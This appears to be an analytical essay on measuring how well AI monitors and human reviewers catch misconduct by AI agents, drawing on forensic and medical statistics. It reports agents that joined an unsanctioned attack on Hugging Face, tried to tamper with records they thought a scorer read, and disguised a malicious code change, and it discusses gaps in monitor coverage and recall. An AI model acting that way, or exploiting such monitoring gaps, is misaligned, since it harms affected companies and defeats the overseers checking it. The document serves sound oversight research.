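Correlations of this size are normal among language models. Gorbett and colleagues found averages close to 0.3, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average of 0.39 among nine AI judges, with individual pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges also shared a bias toward the label "contradiction", which made up about half of their wrong answers on those 51 items but was the right answer for only 16.5% of all the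 items.

The title refers to a standard formula for how many independent votes a group of correlated judges is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 provide about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would provide only as much evidence as 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges.

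A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a vote among 15 models got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so that answer often won the vote.

A second monitor from another company can still make the same mistakes as the first. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory comparison of four OpenAI and Anthropic models on 46 hard science questions, all four got the same six questions wrong. When models from both companies chose the same wrong answer, they tended to be confident in it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions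 they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

These studies used quiz questions and short claims, so nobody can infer the correlation between two monitors' false flags from them. Two models can both get a multiple-choice question wrong and still give different answers, but two monitors that wrongly flag the same episode have by definition made the same mistake. The relevant measure is how often that happens, which a company can find by running both monitors on episodes it knows to be harmless.

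Pairing models from different families made little difference in Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, but the judges were often wrong, and about half of the overlap in their errors would have occurred even if the errors were independent. For two monitors that each flag only 1% of harmless episodes, however, cutting the correlation from 0.36 (the average within families) to 0.26 (the average across families) would be worthwhile, because it would reduce their joint false flags from 0.37% to 0.27% of harmless episodes. But the gain would disappear if the monitor from the other family were less accurate and flagged 2% of harmless episodes, since the joint rate would then be 0.38%.

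A researcher who works on monitoring at OpenAI says the company checks every episode more than once, with different monitors that include older models. Users had objected that a new model might cover for copies of itself, and using an older model is a sensible precaution against that. But an older model may be less accurate, and it could share many of the newer model's habits because it comes from the same company. The researcher prefers to rely mainly on the most capable models for now, partly because the misbehaviour OpenAI sees mostly comes from an obsession with completing the task.

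### The model's reasoning and its answers

An agent's written reasoning is new evidence only if the monitor hasn't already read it. OpenAI's monitor reads the reasoning, but one of Anthropic's monitors receives only the agent's output, so a reviewer who reads the agent's reasoning after a flag from that monitor sees evidence the flag didn't depend on. The reasoning can still mislead the reviewer, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that the real systems around it were part of a simulation.

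Admissions are usually better evidence than excuses, because an agent that was breaking its instructions might easily write an innocent explanation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) quotes an agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face. It had reasoned that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then carried on because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. An agent following its instructions would have little reason to write that.

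In this incident, the reasoning was probably more trustworthy than the record of the agents' actions. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with that record, because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read it. METR searched for agents planning to disguise their reasoning from the scorer and found none. It isn't sure why, but notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. If a model had learned that people would judge it by its reasoning, that reasoning would be weaker evidence.

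Questioning the model afterwards often adds less than it seems to. A fresh copy of the model asked to explain the transcript is just another reader of it. Even if the company restarts the original conversation, the model may agree with an accusing question or repeat its earlier excuse. Its answer is most useful when it leads to something people can check. If the model says it saved a copy of the data in a folder that the transcript never mentions, and staff find the copy there, that is strong evidence even if nobody trusts the model.

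### Running the task again

A re-run is evidence about the model's tendencies, not about what happened in the flagged episode. Suppose a monitor flags an agent for deleting a colleague's files, and the company gives the same model the same task 100 more times. If the model deletes the files in 30 of those runs, the company has learned that it often does this on this task. The company still doesn't know whether the original deletion happened, or whether the colleague had agreed to it.

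Re-runs can affect the verdict indirectly, much as John Puckett's previous convictions affected the case against him. If the records leave it unclear whether the agent or a faulty script deleted the files, the agent is more likely to be responsible if the model often deletes files in re-runs. Finding no deletions in 100 re-runs makes the agent less likely to be responsible but doesn't rule it out. If the model deletes files once in 1,000 runs, 100 re-runs will show no deletions about 90% of the time. The flagged episode may well be that unusual, since the monitor picked it out of a million.

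The company also has to judge the re-runs. If it uses the monitor that raised the original flag, and that monitor mistakes a routine clean-up for sabotage, then 100 re-runs may produce 100 more false flags that look like overwhelming confirmation.

Re-runs are, however, the right way to answer questions about the model itself. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate what motives drove the misbehaviour in serious incidents and how those motives arose from training and deployment. A company can test a theory about motives by changing one feature of the situation at a time, as Anthropic did when it restarted Claude Mythos 5 with edited evidence.

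METR couldn't re-run the agents after the Hugging Face attack because about 95% of them were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. Even with access, re-running one agent alone wouldn't have recreated the episode, because the agents influenced each other through an unsanctioned message board that about 1,200 of them used.

### What METR could check outside the transcripts

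Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Because the board was stored separately from the transcripts, they could check each against the other.

Checking a random sample of messages against the transcripts revealed a gap that reading the transcripts more carefully would not have. OpenAI had at first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to a transcript they had, and OpenAI later found three more. The transcripts therefore covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI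 then supplied about 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board, some of which the investigators already had. When they repeated the test, 93 of 100 messages led to the exact action that had posted them, and nearly all the rest led to an agent in the set.

Outside evidence also supported the timeline. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so METR estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. OpenAI retrieved the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. METR relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the intrusion, and the transcripts matched Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access.

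Hugging Face, the company affected, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before METR's investigation began. It had detected the intrusion itself. It found that someone had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI's transcripts could show what the agents had tried to do to Hugging Face, but Hugging Face could tell much better what had changed on its own systems.

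METR's conclusions about motives rested almost entirely on the transcripts. An AI analyst labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in how their test was scored. The investigators didn't have time to inspect these labels closely. Outside records couldn't settle the agents' motives either, because a message on the board shows what an agent told other agents, which may not be why it acted.

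Another concern is that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The analyst often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change to private code as if it were harmless, and the analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst then reviewed the case and said that the first might have *overstated* the problem, since the other agents had approved the change. METR found no sign that either analyst was lying, but the second review had made their shared error worse.

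This bias matters less for conclusions that METR could test against the board than for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, where METR relied on the same model to find the examples. An analyst inclined to excuse deception would make it look rarer than it was.

A record adds most when the agent could neither write to it nor alter it. Even the board wasn't completely outside the agents' control. By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained administrator access that might have let them change or delete messages. METR saw some failed attempts to do this in the transcripts, but it had no transcripts from those last days. It considers successful tampering unlikely.

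The official accounts of the incident aren't fully independent either. OpenAI drew partly on METR's findings for its report, which it published the same day as METR's, and METR depended on OpenAI for its data. If the two agree about the agents' motives, readers shouldn't count that as confirmation from two separate investigations. In its technical report, OpenAI similarly says that the security controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack should be independent of one another.

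### Stopping at the first incriminating item

Investigators who suspect an agent may check one source after another and stop when they find something incriminating. In the earlier example of ten unrelated places, each had a 5% chance of containing an incriminating item when the episode was harmless. Suppose the chance is 30% when the episode is bad. If a check finds something, its likelihood ratio is 30/5, or 6. If it finds nothing, the ratio is 70/95, or about 0.74, which is weak evidence that the episode was harmless. The likelihood ratio for the whole search is the product of the ratios for every check, including those that found nothing.

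| Result of the search | Likelihood ratio of all the checks together |
| --- | --- |
| Incriminating item in the first place | 6 |
| One empty place, then an item | 4.4 |
| Three empty places, then an item | 2.4 |
| Six empty places, then an item | 0.96 |
| Nine empty places, then an item | 0.38 |

If an investigator finds an item in the seventh place searched, after six empty ones, the odds therefore barely change. If the item turns up only in the tenth place, the search as a whole is evidence that the episode was harmless. But if the investigator reports only the item, readers may multiply the odds by 6 regardless of how many places were empty.

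The distortion comes from not reporting the checks that found nothing, rather than from stopping early. An item found in the first place checked has a ratio of 6, even if the investigators would have checked nine more places had they found nothing. But if readers know only that the investigators were willing to search all ten places and found something, the ratio is about 2.4, because such a search would succeed in 97% of bad episodes and 40% of harmless ones.

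Finding nothing in a place is strong evidence that an episode was harmless if a bad episode would nearly always leave a trace there. It changes almost nothing if the place would contain something in 6% of bad episodes and 5% of harmless ones. A list of checks should therefore include both what the investigators expected to find in each place and what they found. It should also include places where an innocent explanation might turn up, such as a message giving the agent permission.

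METR's report is a good model in this respect. Its appendix describes twelve searches of the full set of transcripts, including some that found little or nothing. The search for agents that had considered warning humans returned ten results, but only three to six were real, and none of those agents went on to warn anyone. METR also says which results it barely had time to read, including those from the searches for large joint projects and for sophisticated ways of evading security checks. Readers can't treat those searches as empty, because nobody knows what a closer look would have found. The list isn't quite complete, because METR acknowledges that it ran other searches during its first visit that it no longer remembers.

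## What do confirmed flags say about the episodes nobody reviewed?

Suppose a monitor reads a million episodes and flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm 200. If all 200 confirmations are correct, the monitor's precision is 20%. False confirmations would make its precision look higher than it is. The monitor's recall is unknown because nobody has reviewed the other 999,000 episodes. If 1 in 10,000 of those is bad, the monitor missed about 100 bad episodes and caught 200 out of 300, so its recall is about 67%. If 1 in 1,000 is bad, it missed about 1,000, and its recall is about 17%. The reviewers would see the same flags and confirm the same 200 in both cases.

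Changes in the number of confirmed episodes over time are just as hard to interpret. If reviewers confirm only 100 the next month, the agents may be behaving better, or the monitor may be missing more bad behavior.

Medical researchers call this partial verification, because only some patients have the definitive test that shows whether the first test was right. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. According to de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, if the first test's result alone determines who has the definitive test, estimates of precision remain sound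 but estimates of recall don't. If researchers leave out the unchecked patients, their estimate of recall is too high. If they check only patients who tested positive, the estimate is 100%, because the data contain no missed cases.

This mistake is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had this bias and that their researchers hadn't recognised it.

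### Estimating what the monitor missed

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that medical researchers have used widely. It requires definitive results for at least some people who tested negative. Researchers calculate what share of those people have the disease and assume that the share is the same among the negatives nobody checked. They do the same for the positives and then calculate recall from the completed totals. For a monitor, the formula is:

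recall = (n₁ × b₁) / (n₁ × b₁ + n₂ × b₂)

- n₁ is the number of flagged episodes, and b₁ is the share of reviewed flagged episodes that were bad.
- n₂ is the number of unflagged episodes, and b₂ is the share of reviewed unflagged episodes that were bad.

Cronin and Vickers apply the correction to an invented cancer screening programme with 500 patients.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
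| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers the biopsies found | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers among all patients | 67 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only one in ten patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so each cancer found by those biopsies represents about ten. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

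The correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers can't test this assumption with the data they have. AI companies could easily violate it. If staff open unflagged episodes mainly when somebody has complained about them, b₂ will be too high and the company will overestimate how much the monitor missed. If reviewers read only the most worrying flags, b₁ will be too high. Anthropic's researchers read only the few flags that its filter and summarising tool select, so the share they confirm doesn't apply to the other flags.

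Another mistake is to check negative results with a weaker test. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether being able to straighten the elbow rules out a fracture. Patients who couldn't straighten it had an X-ray, while most who could got only a follow-up phone call. But 181 of the patients who could had an X-ray anyway. Estimates based on those X-rays showed that the test ruled out fractures less reliably than the study had reported. A company makes a similar mistake if it investigates flagged episodes thoroughly but treats unflagged ones as harmless because nobody complained.

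### When a random sample finds nothing

Suppose reviewers read 600 randomly chosen unflagged episodes from the opening example and find nothing wrong. The Begg and Greenes formula then gives a recall of 100%. If the reviewers had found one bad episode, the formula would estimate that the monitor had missed 1,665 and that its recall was 11%.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. A 2004 study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected recall of 100%. Of the 435 women in the study, 122 had the definitive examination, and none of those examined after testing negative had the disease. One diseased woman among them would have cut the estimate to 70%. In their simulations of 5,000 patients, a tenth of whom had the definitive test, the correction was about right on average, but individual results varied as much as in a study of 100 patients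 who all had the definitive test.

When a sample contains no bad episodes, it is better to calculate how high the bad share could be. If a share q of the unflagged episodes is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all harmless is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so the upper limit on q is about 3/n with 95% confidence. The earlier limits on a monitor's false-flag rate also came from this calculation, called the rule of three.

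| Clean reviews of unflagged episodes | Upper limit on their bad share | Most bad episodes the monitor could have missed | Lowest possible recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 0.5% | about 5,000 | 4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 17% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 | 67% |
| 135,000 | 0.002% | about 22 | 90% |

Even if the log held 100 missed episodes, a sample of 600 would contain none of them 94% of the time. At Anthropic's pace of about 50 episodes a week, reviewing 600 would take 12 weeks and reviewing 30,000 would take more than 11 years. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, reviewers should expect to find three bad episodes in the larger sample, so it is likely to contain none only if the rate is well below that.

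These limits assume that reviewers recognise every bad episode they read. If they recognise only half, each limit doubles. Reviewers may well do worse on unflagged episodes than on flagged ones, because an omission in the transcript that made the monitor miss a bad episode can make reviewers miss it too.

### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

Machine learning researchers face a closely related problem called selective labels, in which they know the outcome only for cases that somebody chose to examine or act on. Lakkaraju and colleagues named it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases them.

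D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, the repayment records showed which of them was right, but there were no such records for loans that the officer had refused and the system would have approved.

A company faces this problem when it replaces its monitor. Suppose the old monitor caught 200 of 300 bad episodes, and a new one would catch 180 of those 200 plus 90 of the 100 that the old one missed. Recall would rise from 67% to 90%. But if the company tests both monitors on the episodes it has already confirmed as bad, the new one looks worse, scoring 90% against the old one's 100%, because the old monitor flagged every confirmed episode.

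D'Amour explains that without further assumptions, researchers can only calculate a range for such cases, from none of the unknown outcomes being bad to all of them being bad. If the new monitor raises 400 flags on episodes nobody has reviewed, anywhere from 0 to 400 of them could be correct. The known cases may be a poor guide to the rest. A loan officer, for example, may have approved applicants based on impressions that nobody recorded.

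*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links selective labels to the medical problem of partial verification. AI companies can get the missing labels more easily than doctors or courts, because they can open any transcript they have kept, and reviewing it mainly takes staff time. Doctors can't take a biopsy if no scan has shown them where to look, and a court can't release a dangerous defendant to complete a dataset.

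### An audit of 20,000 mental-health conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined how often Ash, a mental-health chatbot, failed to offer crisis resources, such as a helpline number, to users who showed signs of suicide risk or self-harm. The study combined a review of flagged conversations with a random sample. Four of the six researchers work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

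Ash has a separate safety classifier that shows users a banner with crisis resources. For the audit, an AI judge read each of 20,000 randomly chosen conversations four times. Psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not. In September 2025, one flag in four readings was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists. That produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so the December audit required three flags.

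| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of those, already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as showing risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but with no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

Stamatis and colleagues divide the 3 failures by all 800 flagged conversations and report a failure rate of 0.38%. Many of those conversations showed no risk, so this isn't the failure rate among users at risk. Ash failed in 3 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, or 3.75%.

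The researchers also drew 600 conversations at random from the 20,000 and gave them to clinicians who couldn't see the judge's or the classifier's output. The clinicians found six that showed risk, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. The judge had flagged these six and five others, so in this sample its recall was 100% and its precision was 55%. But with only six cases, its true recall could be as low as 54%.

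Because the clinicians found no failures in the random sample, the rule of three puts the failure rate across all conversations below 0.5%. That allows up to 100 failures among the 20,000, compared with the three revealed by the flags. Stamatis and colleagues also give a much lower estimate of three to about 5.5 failures, which they get by dividing the three known failures by the judge's possible recall. This assumes that the judge recognises risk as often when Ash fails to respond as when it responds well, but Ash had responded in all six cases in the random sample. If a user hints at self-harm so indirectly that Ash doesn't notice, the judge may not notice either.

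In 318 of the conversations flagged in the September audit, the judge had raised a flag in only one or two of the four readings, too few to count under the December rule. None of these was a failure, which puts the failure rate in this group below about 0.9%. Reading cases just below the threshold can be much more efficient than reading a random sample. Suppose 67 of the 100 bad episodes that a monitor missed are among the 10,000 that came closest to being flagged. Reading 600 of those 10,000 should turn up about four bad episodes. But it would miss bad episodes that the monitor scored far below the threshold.

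The random sample was informative about the judge because about 1% of the conversations showed risk. If only 1 in 10,000 had, a sample of 600 would probably have contained no cases. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample couldn't detect very rare failures, and that users who agreed to share data for research may differ from other users.

### Planted test transcripts

When real misconduct is too rare to find by sampling, a company can create examples. OpenAI and Anthropic both add artificial transcripts of an AI misbehaving and check whether their monitors flag them. The company knows that each one is bad, so it can measure recall directly. If a monitor flags all of 300 planted transcripts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate for that kind of transcript. This takes far less work than reading tens of thousands of ordinary episodes.

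GovAI's analysis finds that what the two companies publish still isn't enough for outsiders to judge how effective their monitoring is. One reason is that a flag is only one stage of the process:

overall recall = share monitored × share flagged × share the filter keeps × share reviewers escalate

If the four shares are 90%, 95%, 80% and 90% of the bad episodes that reached each stage, every stage looks fairly good, but the company acts on only 62% of all bad episodes. GovAI therefore wants companies to report how much of each type of AI use they monitor, how many planted transcripts reach human reviewers, and how many of those the reviewers escalate. It also wants them to report how long they take to detect an attack, since a correct flag may come too late to prevent the damage.

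GovAI objects that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag planted transcripts but not how often those transcripts reach a reviewer. In Anthropic's one test of its filter, four of five planted transcripts got through, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Anthropic also says it regularly changes the filter without measuring the effect on recall, so even a large test could soon be out of date.

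GovAI's last recommendation is that planted attacks should resemble real ones. Anthropic's monitor that reads both prompts and outputs flagged every artificial transcript of dangerous or scheming behaviour in one test set, but only five of seven real internal transcripts that staff had picked out as reckless or a security risk. Seven transcripts are too few to show that real misconduct is harder to catch, but the difference fits GovAI's concern. People who write test transcripts can include only the kinds of misconduct they have thought of.

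Planting transcripts also can't show whether real transcripts are missing from the search. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff discovered that their July review of cybersecurity tests had overlooked a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. That set contained the fourth incident. Neither a perfect monitor nor a random sample would have found it in the original 141,006 runs, because it wasn't among them. The later scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, but this is weak evidence of its recall, because a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

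Coverage matters in routine monitoring too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, only about half of the text from the company's agent setups reached the monitor that reads prompts. Anthropic says it has since extended monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its most advanced models.

### Misconduct that employees report

OpenAI's monitor caught every episode that employees reported separately. This would be good evidence of high recall if employees were equally likely to notice any bad episode. If they notice only the obvious ones, as GovAI warns, the record could be very misleading.

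Suppose 100 of the 300 bad episodes are obvious and 200 are subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones, so its recall is 67%. If employees report only obvious cases, the monitor will have flagged 100% of the episodes they report. The number of reports also matters. If employees reported 30 episodes and the monitor had flagged them all, it could still be missing up to 10% of the kind of episode that employees report.

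The researcher who works on monitoring at OpenAI argues that the monitor should also catch less obvious cases, because current models' written reasoning seems easy to monitor and hard for the models to control. A monitor that reads this reasoning should therefore detect a model planning to evade it. The argument is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of what the monitor catches. In Anthropic's test of its own monitor on the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the monitor caught far less when it could read the model's reasoning.

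### Does a company need to catch every bad episode?

Anthropic argues that its monitoring doesn't need to catch every bad episode, because a model that attacked the company would probably do so more than once, and a single detection could start an investigation. If a monitor catches 67% of bad episodes and its misses are independent, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of three attacks. But if the model repeats one kind of attack that the monitor can't detect, the monitor may miss all three.

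The claim about repeated attacks is also weaker than it sounds. Anthropic imagines a model that has many opportunities to attack and does so at the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely. It calculates that even this model has about a 63% chance of attacking either never or at least twice. But that figure combines a 37% chance of no attack with only a 26% chance of two or more. If such a model attacks at all, there is about a 58% chance that it will attack only once. A model with a lower attack rate would be less likely to attack at all, but even more likely to attack only once if it did.

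Anthropic also checks some of its automated systems by reading transcripts that those systems didn't select. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and from automated tests of the model's behaviour. They chose a substantial minority at random, by text search, or by other methods that didn't rely on a model's scores. They report that they "did not observe many important false negatives", meaning bad behaviour that the systems had missed. Outsiders can't estimate recall from this without knowing how many transcripts were chosen at random and how many misses the researchers found.

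Companies have a reason to withhold some of these details. Anthropic left certain weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public version of its report so that future models wouldn't learn about them from search results or training data. That reason applies most strongly to the coverage figures GovAI requested for each type of use, because they could show a model which uses nobody monitors. It applies much less to the number of randomly chosen unflagged transcripts that staff read and how many of them were bad.

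## How can a review be arranged so that a confirmation counts?

A company can control what reviewers know when they open a transcript, when they learn the rest, and which other episodes are in the queue, but not how suspicious a harmless episode looks. Forensic laboratories and breast screening programmes have tried several such arrangements. Most stop one verdict from influencing another, but few help with harmless cases that look suspicious.

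### Blind second review

The most direct remedy is to have a second person judge the same material without knowing the first person's conclusion. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* reports a field study of real firearms cases, in which examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. Second examiners disagreed with 12.5% of the first examiners' conclusions when they knew those conclusions and with 42.3% when they didn't.

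Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" because it gives the impression that two people reached the same answer separately. The field study supports this point, but nobody knew the right answers in those cases, so the study can't show whether the blind examiners caught more mistakes or made more of their own.

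Breast screening provides a better test, because follow-up examinations show which women had cancer. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covers 1.1 million women at 43 English centres, where two readers examine every woman's mammograms. For about a third of the women, software hid the first reader's opinion from the second. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second agreed 67% of the time if they could see that opinion and 61% if they couldn't. The table combines the study's counts to separate women in whom screening found cancer from the rest.

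| | Second reader could see the first opinion | Second reader was blind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with a recall, cancer found | 97% | 96% |
| Agreed with a recall, no cancer found | 62% | 55% |
| Likelihood ratio of the agreement | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The false confirmation rate was seven percentage points lower with blinding, but most false confirmations remained. Blinded second readers still looked at the same images as the first readers, and a harmless shadow that worried one reader often worried the other. Blinding may not explain the whole difference, because centres weren't assigned to it at random. First readers, who had no earlier reading to copy, also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded.

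The effect of blinding also depends on how a programme settles disagreements. The English centres sent them to a third reader or a group. With blinding, 22.1% of the women they finally recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6% without it, and they detected about the same share of cancers. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with a Dutch programme that recalled every woman the readers disagreed about. There, blinding raised the share of cancers detected from 76% to 83%, but also raised false alarms from 2.2% to 2.6% of women screened. A company therefore needs to decide in advance what a split verdict means. Requiring both reviewers to say yes makes a confirmation stronger evidence, but the company will then confirm fewer of the bad episodes.

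### Hiding scores and shuffling the queue

Hiding a colleague's verdict from the reviewer doesn't help much if the monitor's severity score is at the top of the screen or the worst cases always come first. In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Gibb and Riemen (2023) describe how the Dutch police search their fingerprint database. They warn that if 95% of successful searches have the right print at the top of the list, examiners may pay less attention to the other candidates. The police were considering hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, but Gibb and Riemen wanted more research first.

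Shuffling probably matters more than hiding the scores. In the earlier experiment with altered candidate lists, examiners' verdicts were affected by a print's position but not by its score. In AI monitoring, however, a shuffled queue may leave a dangerous episode waiting. A company can limit this delay by sorting flags into batches by urgency and shuffling only within each batch.

Neither measure hides the flag if the queue contains only flagged episodes. Adding some unflagged episodes helps a little, but if they make up one in ten, a reviewer will still assume that the monitor flagged each one.

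### Recording a judgment before seeing more

In linear sequential unmasking, an examiner studies the evidence itself, records a judgment and only then receives further information, one piece at a time. *Biased and Biasing* recommends starting with the evidence, then moving to whatever is most objective and least likely to bias the examiner.

The Dutch police have built this into their software. An examiner marks the features of the crime scene print in green, yellow or red, depending on how clear they are, and locks the result. The software then shows the print from the database. If the examiner now notices another feature in the crime scene print, they mark it in blue. The procedure targets the error that FBI examiners made with the Madrid print, when they saw details in it because Brandon Mayfield's print had them. Examiners can still add features after seeing the second print, but anyone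 checking the match can see from the blue marks how much of it depends on those additions.

The evidence that unmasking improves accuracy is thin. *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment* describes experiments outside forensic science in which three of four groups judged more accurately when they considered information in sequence rather than all at once. The fourth group, of jewellers, showed almost no difference. These experiments measured general accuracy, not false matches.

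Experts also disagree about the right order for reviewing evidence. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in an invented abuse case. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's interview, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Eighteen would start with the recording. Some considered the recording the most accurate evidence, while others feared that the child's visible emotions would sway them.

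An AI agent's written reasoning raises the same difficulty, because it may contain the innocent explanation for an action or a misleading excuse. If reviewers record a verdict based on the agent's instructions and actions before they read its reasoning, the company can at least see how often the reasoning changed their minds, and in which direction.

### Mixing in known non-matches

In the filler-control method, the examiner compares a crime scene print with the suspect's print and several fillers, which are prints from people known to be innocent. Because the examiner doesn't know which print is the suspect's, background information about the suspect can't easily influence the choice. And when an examiner picks a filler, it is clearly a mistake.

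*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) reports two experiments, one with 347 undergraduates and one with 105 forensic science students. Some participants compared each crime scene print with the suspect's print alone, and others compared it with the suspect's print and three similar fillers.

| | Suspect's print alone | With three fillers |
| --- | --- | --- |
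| **Undergraduates** | | |
| Matched a guilty suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Matched an innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a match | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| **Forensic science students** | | |
| Matched a guilty suspect | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Matched an innocent suspect | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of a match | 2.2 | 4.6 |

Fillers made a match with the suspect stronger evidence because most wrong picks landed on a filler, not because people made fewer mistakes. When no print was the right one, undergraduates with fillers still picked one 73% of the time. The fillers also made a guilty suspect harder to recognise and a "no match" verdict weaker evidence of innocence. Participants with fillers were more overconfident than those who saw one print, even though they were told whenever they had picked a filler, which should have taught them caution. Professionals might do better,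 since the participants were students and couldn't answer "inconclusive".

Laboratories could use fillers only when a second person verifies a match, rather than for every comparison. In an experiment with novices, *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* found that this would still reduce wrong matches without straining resources.

A lineup doesn't suit transcripts well because it should have at most one right answer, and a set of four flagged episodes could contain several bad ones. A proposal by Max Guyll and Stephanie Madon fits better. In it, an intermediary gives the examiner the real pair of prints and a similar mock pair, without revealing which is which, and the examiner judges each pair separately. The 2025 paper describes this as promising but untested.

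### Written criteria

Reviewers can also count a harmless episode as misconduct by stretching the definition, much as the FBI examiners explained away one difference after another. Writing the criteria before anyone opens the transcript makes this harder. The criteria should cover what a "yes" requires, when to answer "can't tell" and which innocent explanations the reviewer has to consider.

A 2023 test of firearms examiners shows what can happen when the rules are unclear. After many participants declared false matches, a committee of their professional association asked some of them why. According to Scurich and Albright, one thought the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers and had chosen the nearest definite one. Others had treated a lack of clear differences as enough similarity for a match. No experiment described here measures how much written criteria reduce false confirmations.

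The wording of the request matters too. When a US database of ballistic images finds a possible link between two shootings, its output includes the instruction that the "lead must be confirmed by a trained firearms examiner". A review form should ask what the agent did and whether its instructions allowed it, rather than ask for confirmation.

The main drawback of writing criteria in advance is that they can miss new kinds of misconduct. Reviewers therefore need a way to report an episode that seems worrying but doesn't meet the definition. The company can investigate it without counting it as confirmed.

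### Evidence the monitor never saw

None of these arrangements can correct for a transcript that would mislead any reader. To guard against that, the company needs a rule like the Detroit police's, which requires independent evidence beyond a face match and a lineup. It could call an episode confirmed only if something the monitor hadn't read supports the verdict, such as a system log or the account of the person whose files disappeared.

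This rule would exclude some real misconduct, because not every bad episode leaves evidence elsewhere. Suppose reviewers correctly uphold flags on 65 episodes, and outside evidence exists for 40 of them. The other 25 would go unconfirmed, though the company shouldn't ignore them. The company can solve this by labeling episodes "upheld on review" when reviewers judged them bad from the transcript, and "corroborated" when outside evidence supports that judgment.

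### A review queue for transcripts

A company could combine these methods in one weekly queue of 50 episodes. The queue would need decoys, which are flagged episodes the company knows to be harmless.

1. Before the week starts, the company fixes its criteria and lists the outside checks it will make for each type of misconduct.
2. A coordinator who gives no verdicts assembles 30 new flags, 10 decoys, 5 artificial bad episodes that the monitor flagged and 5 unflagged episodes. The coordinator removes the monitor's scores, categories and summaries, and shuffles the queue.
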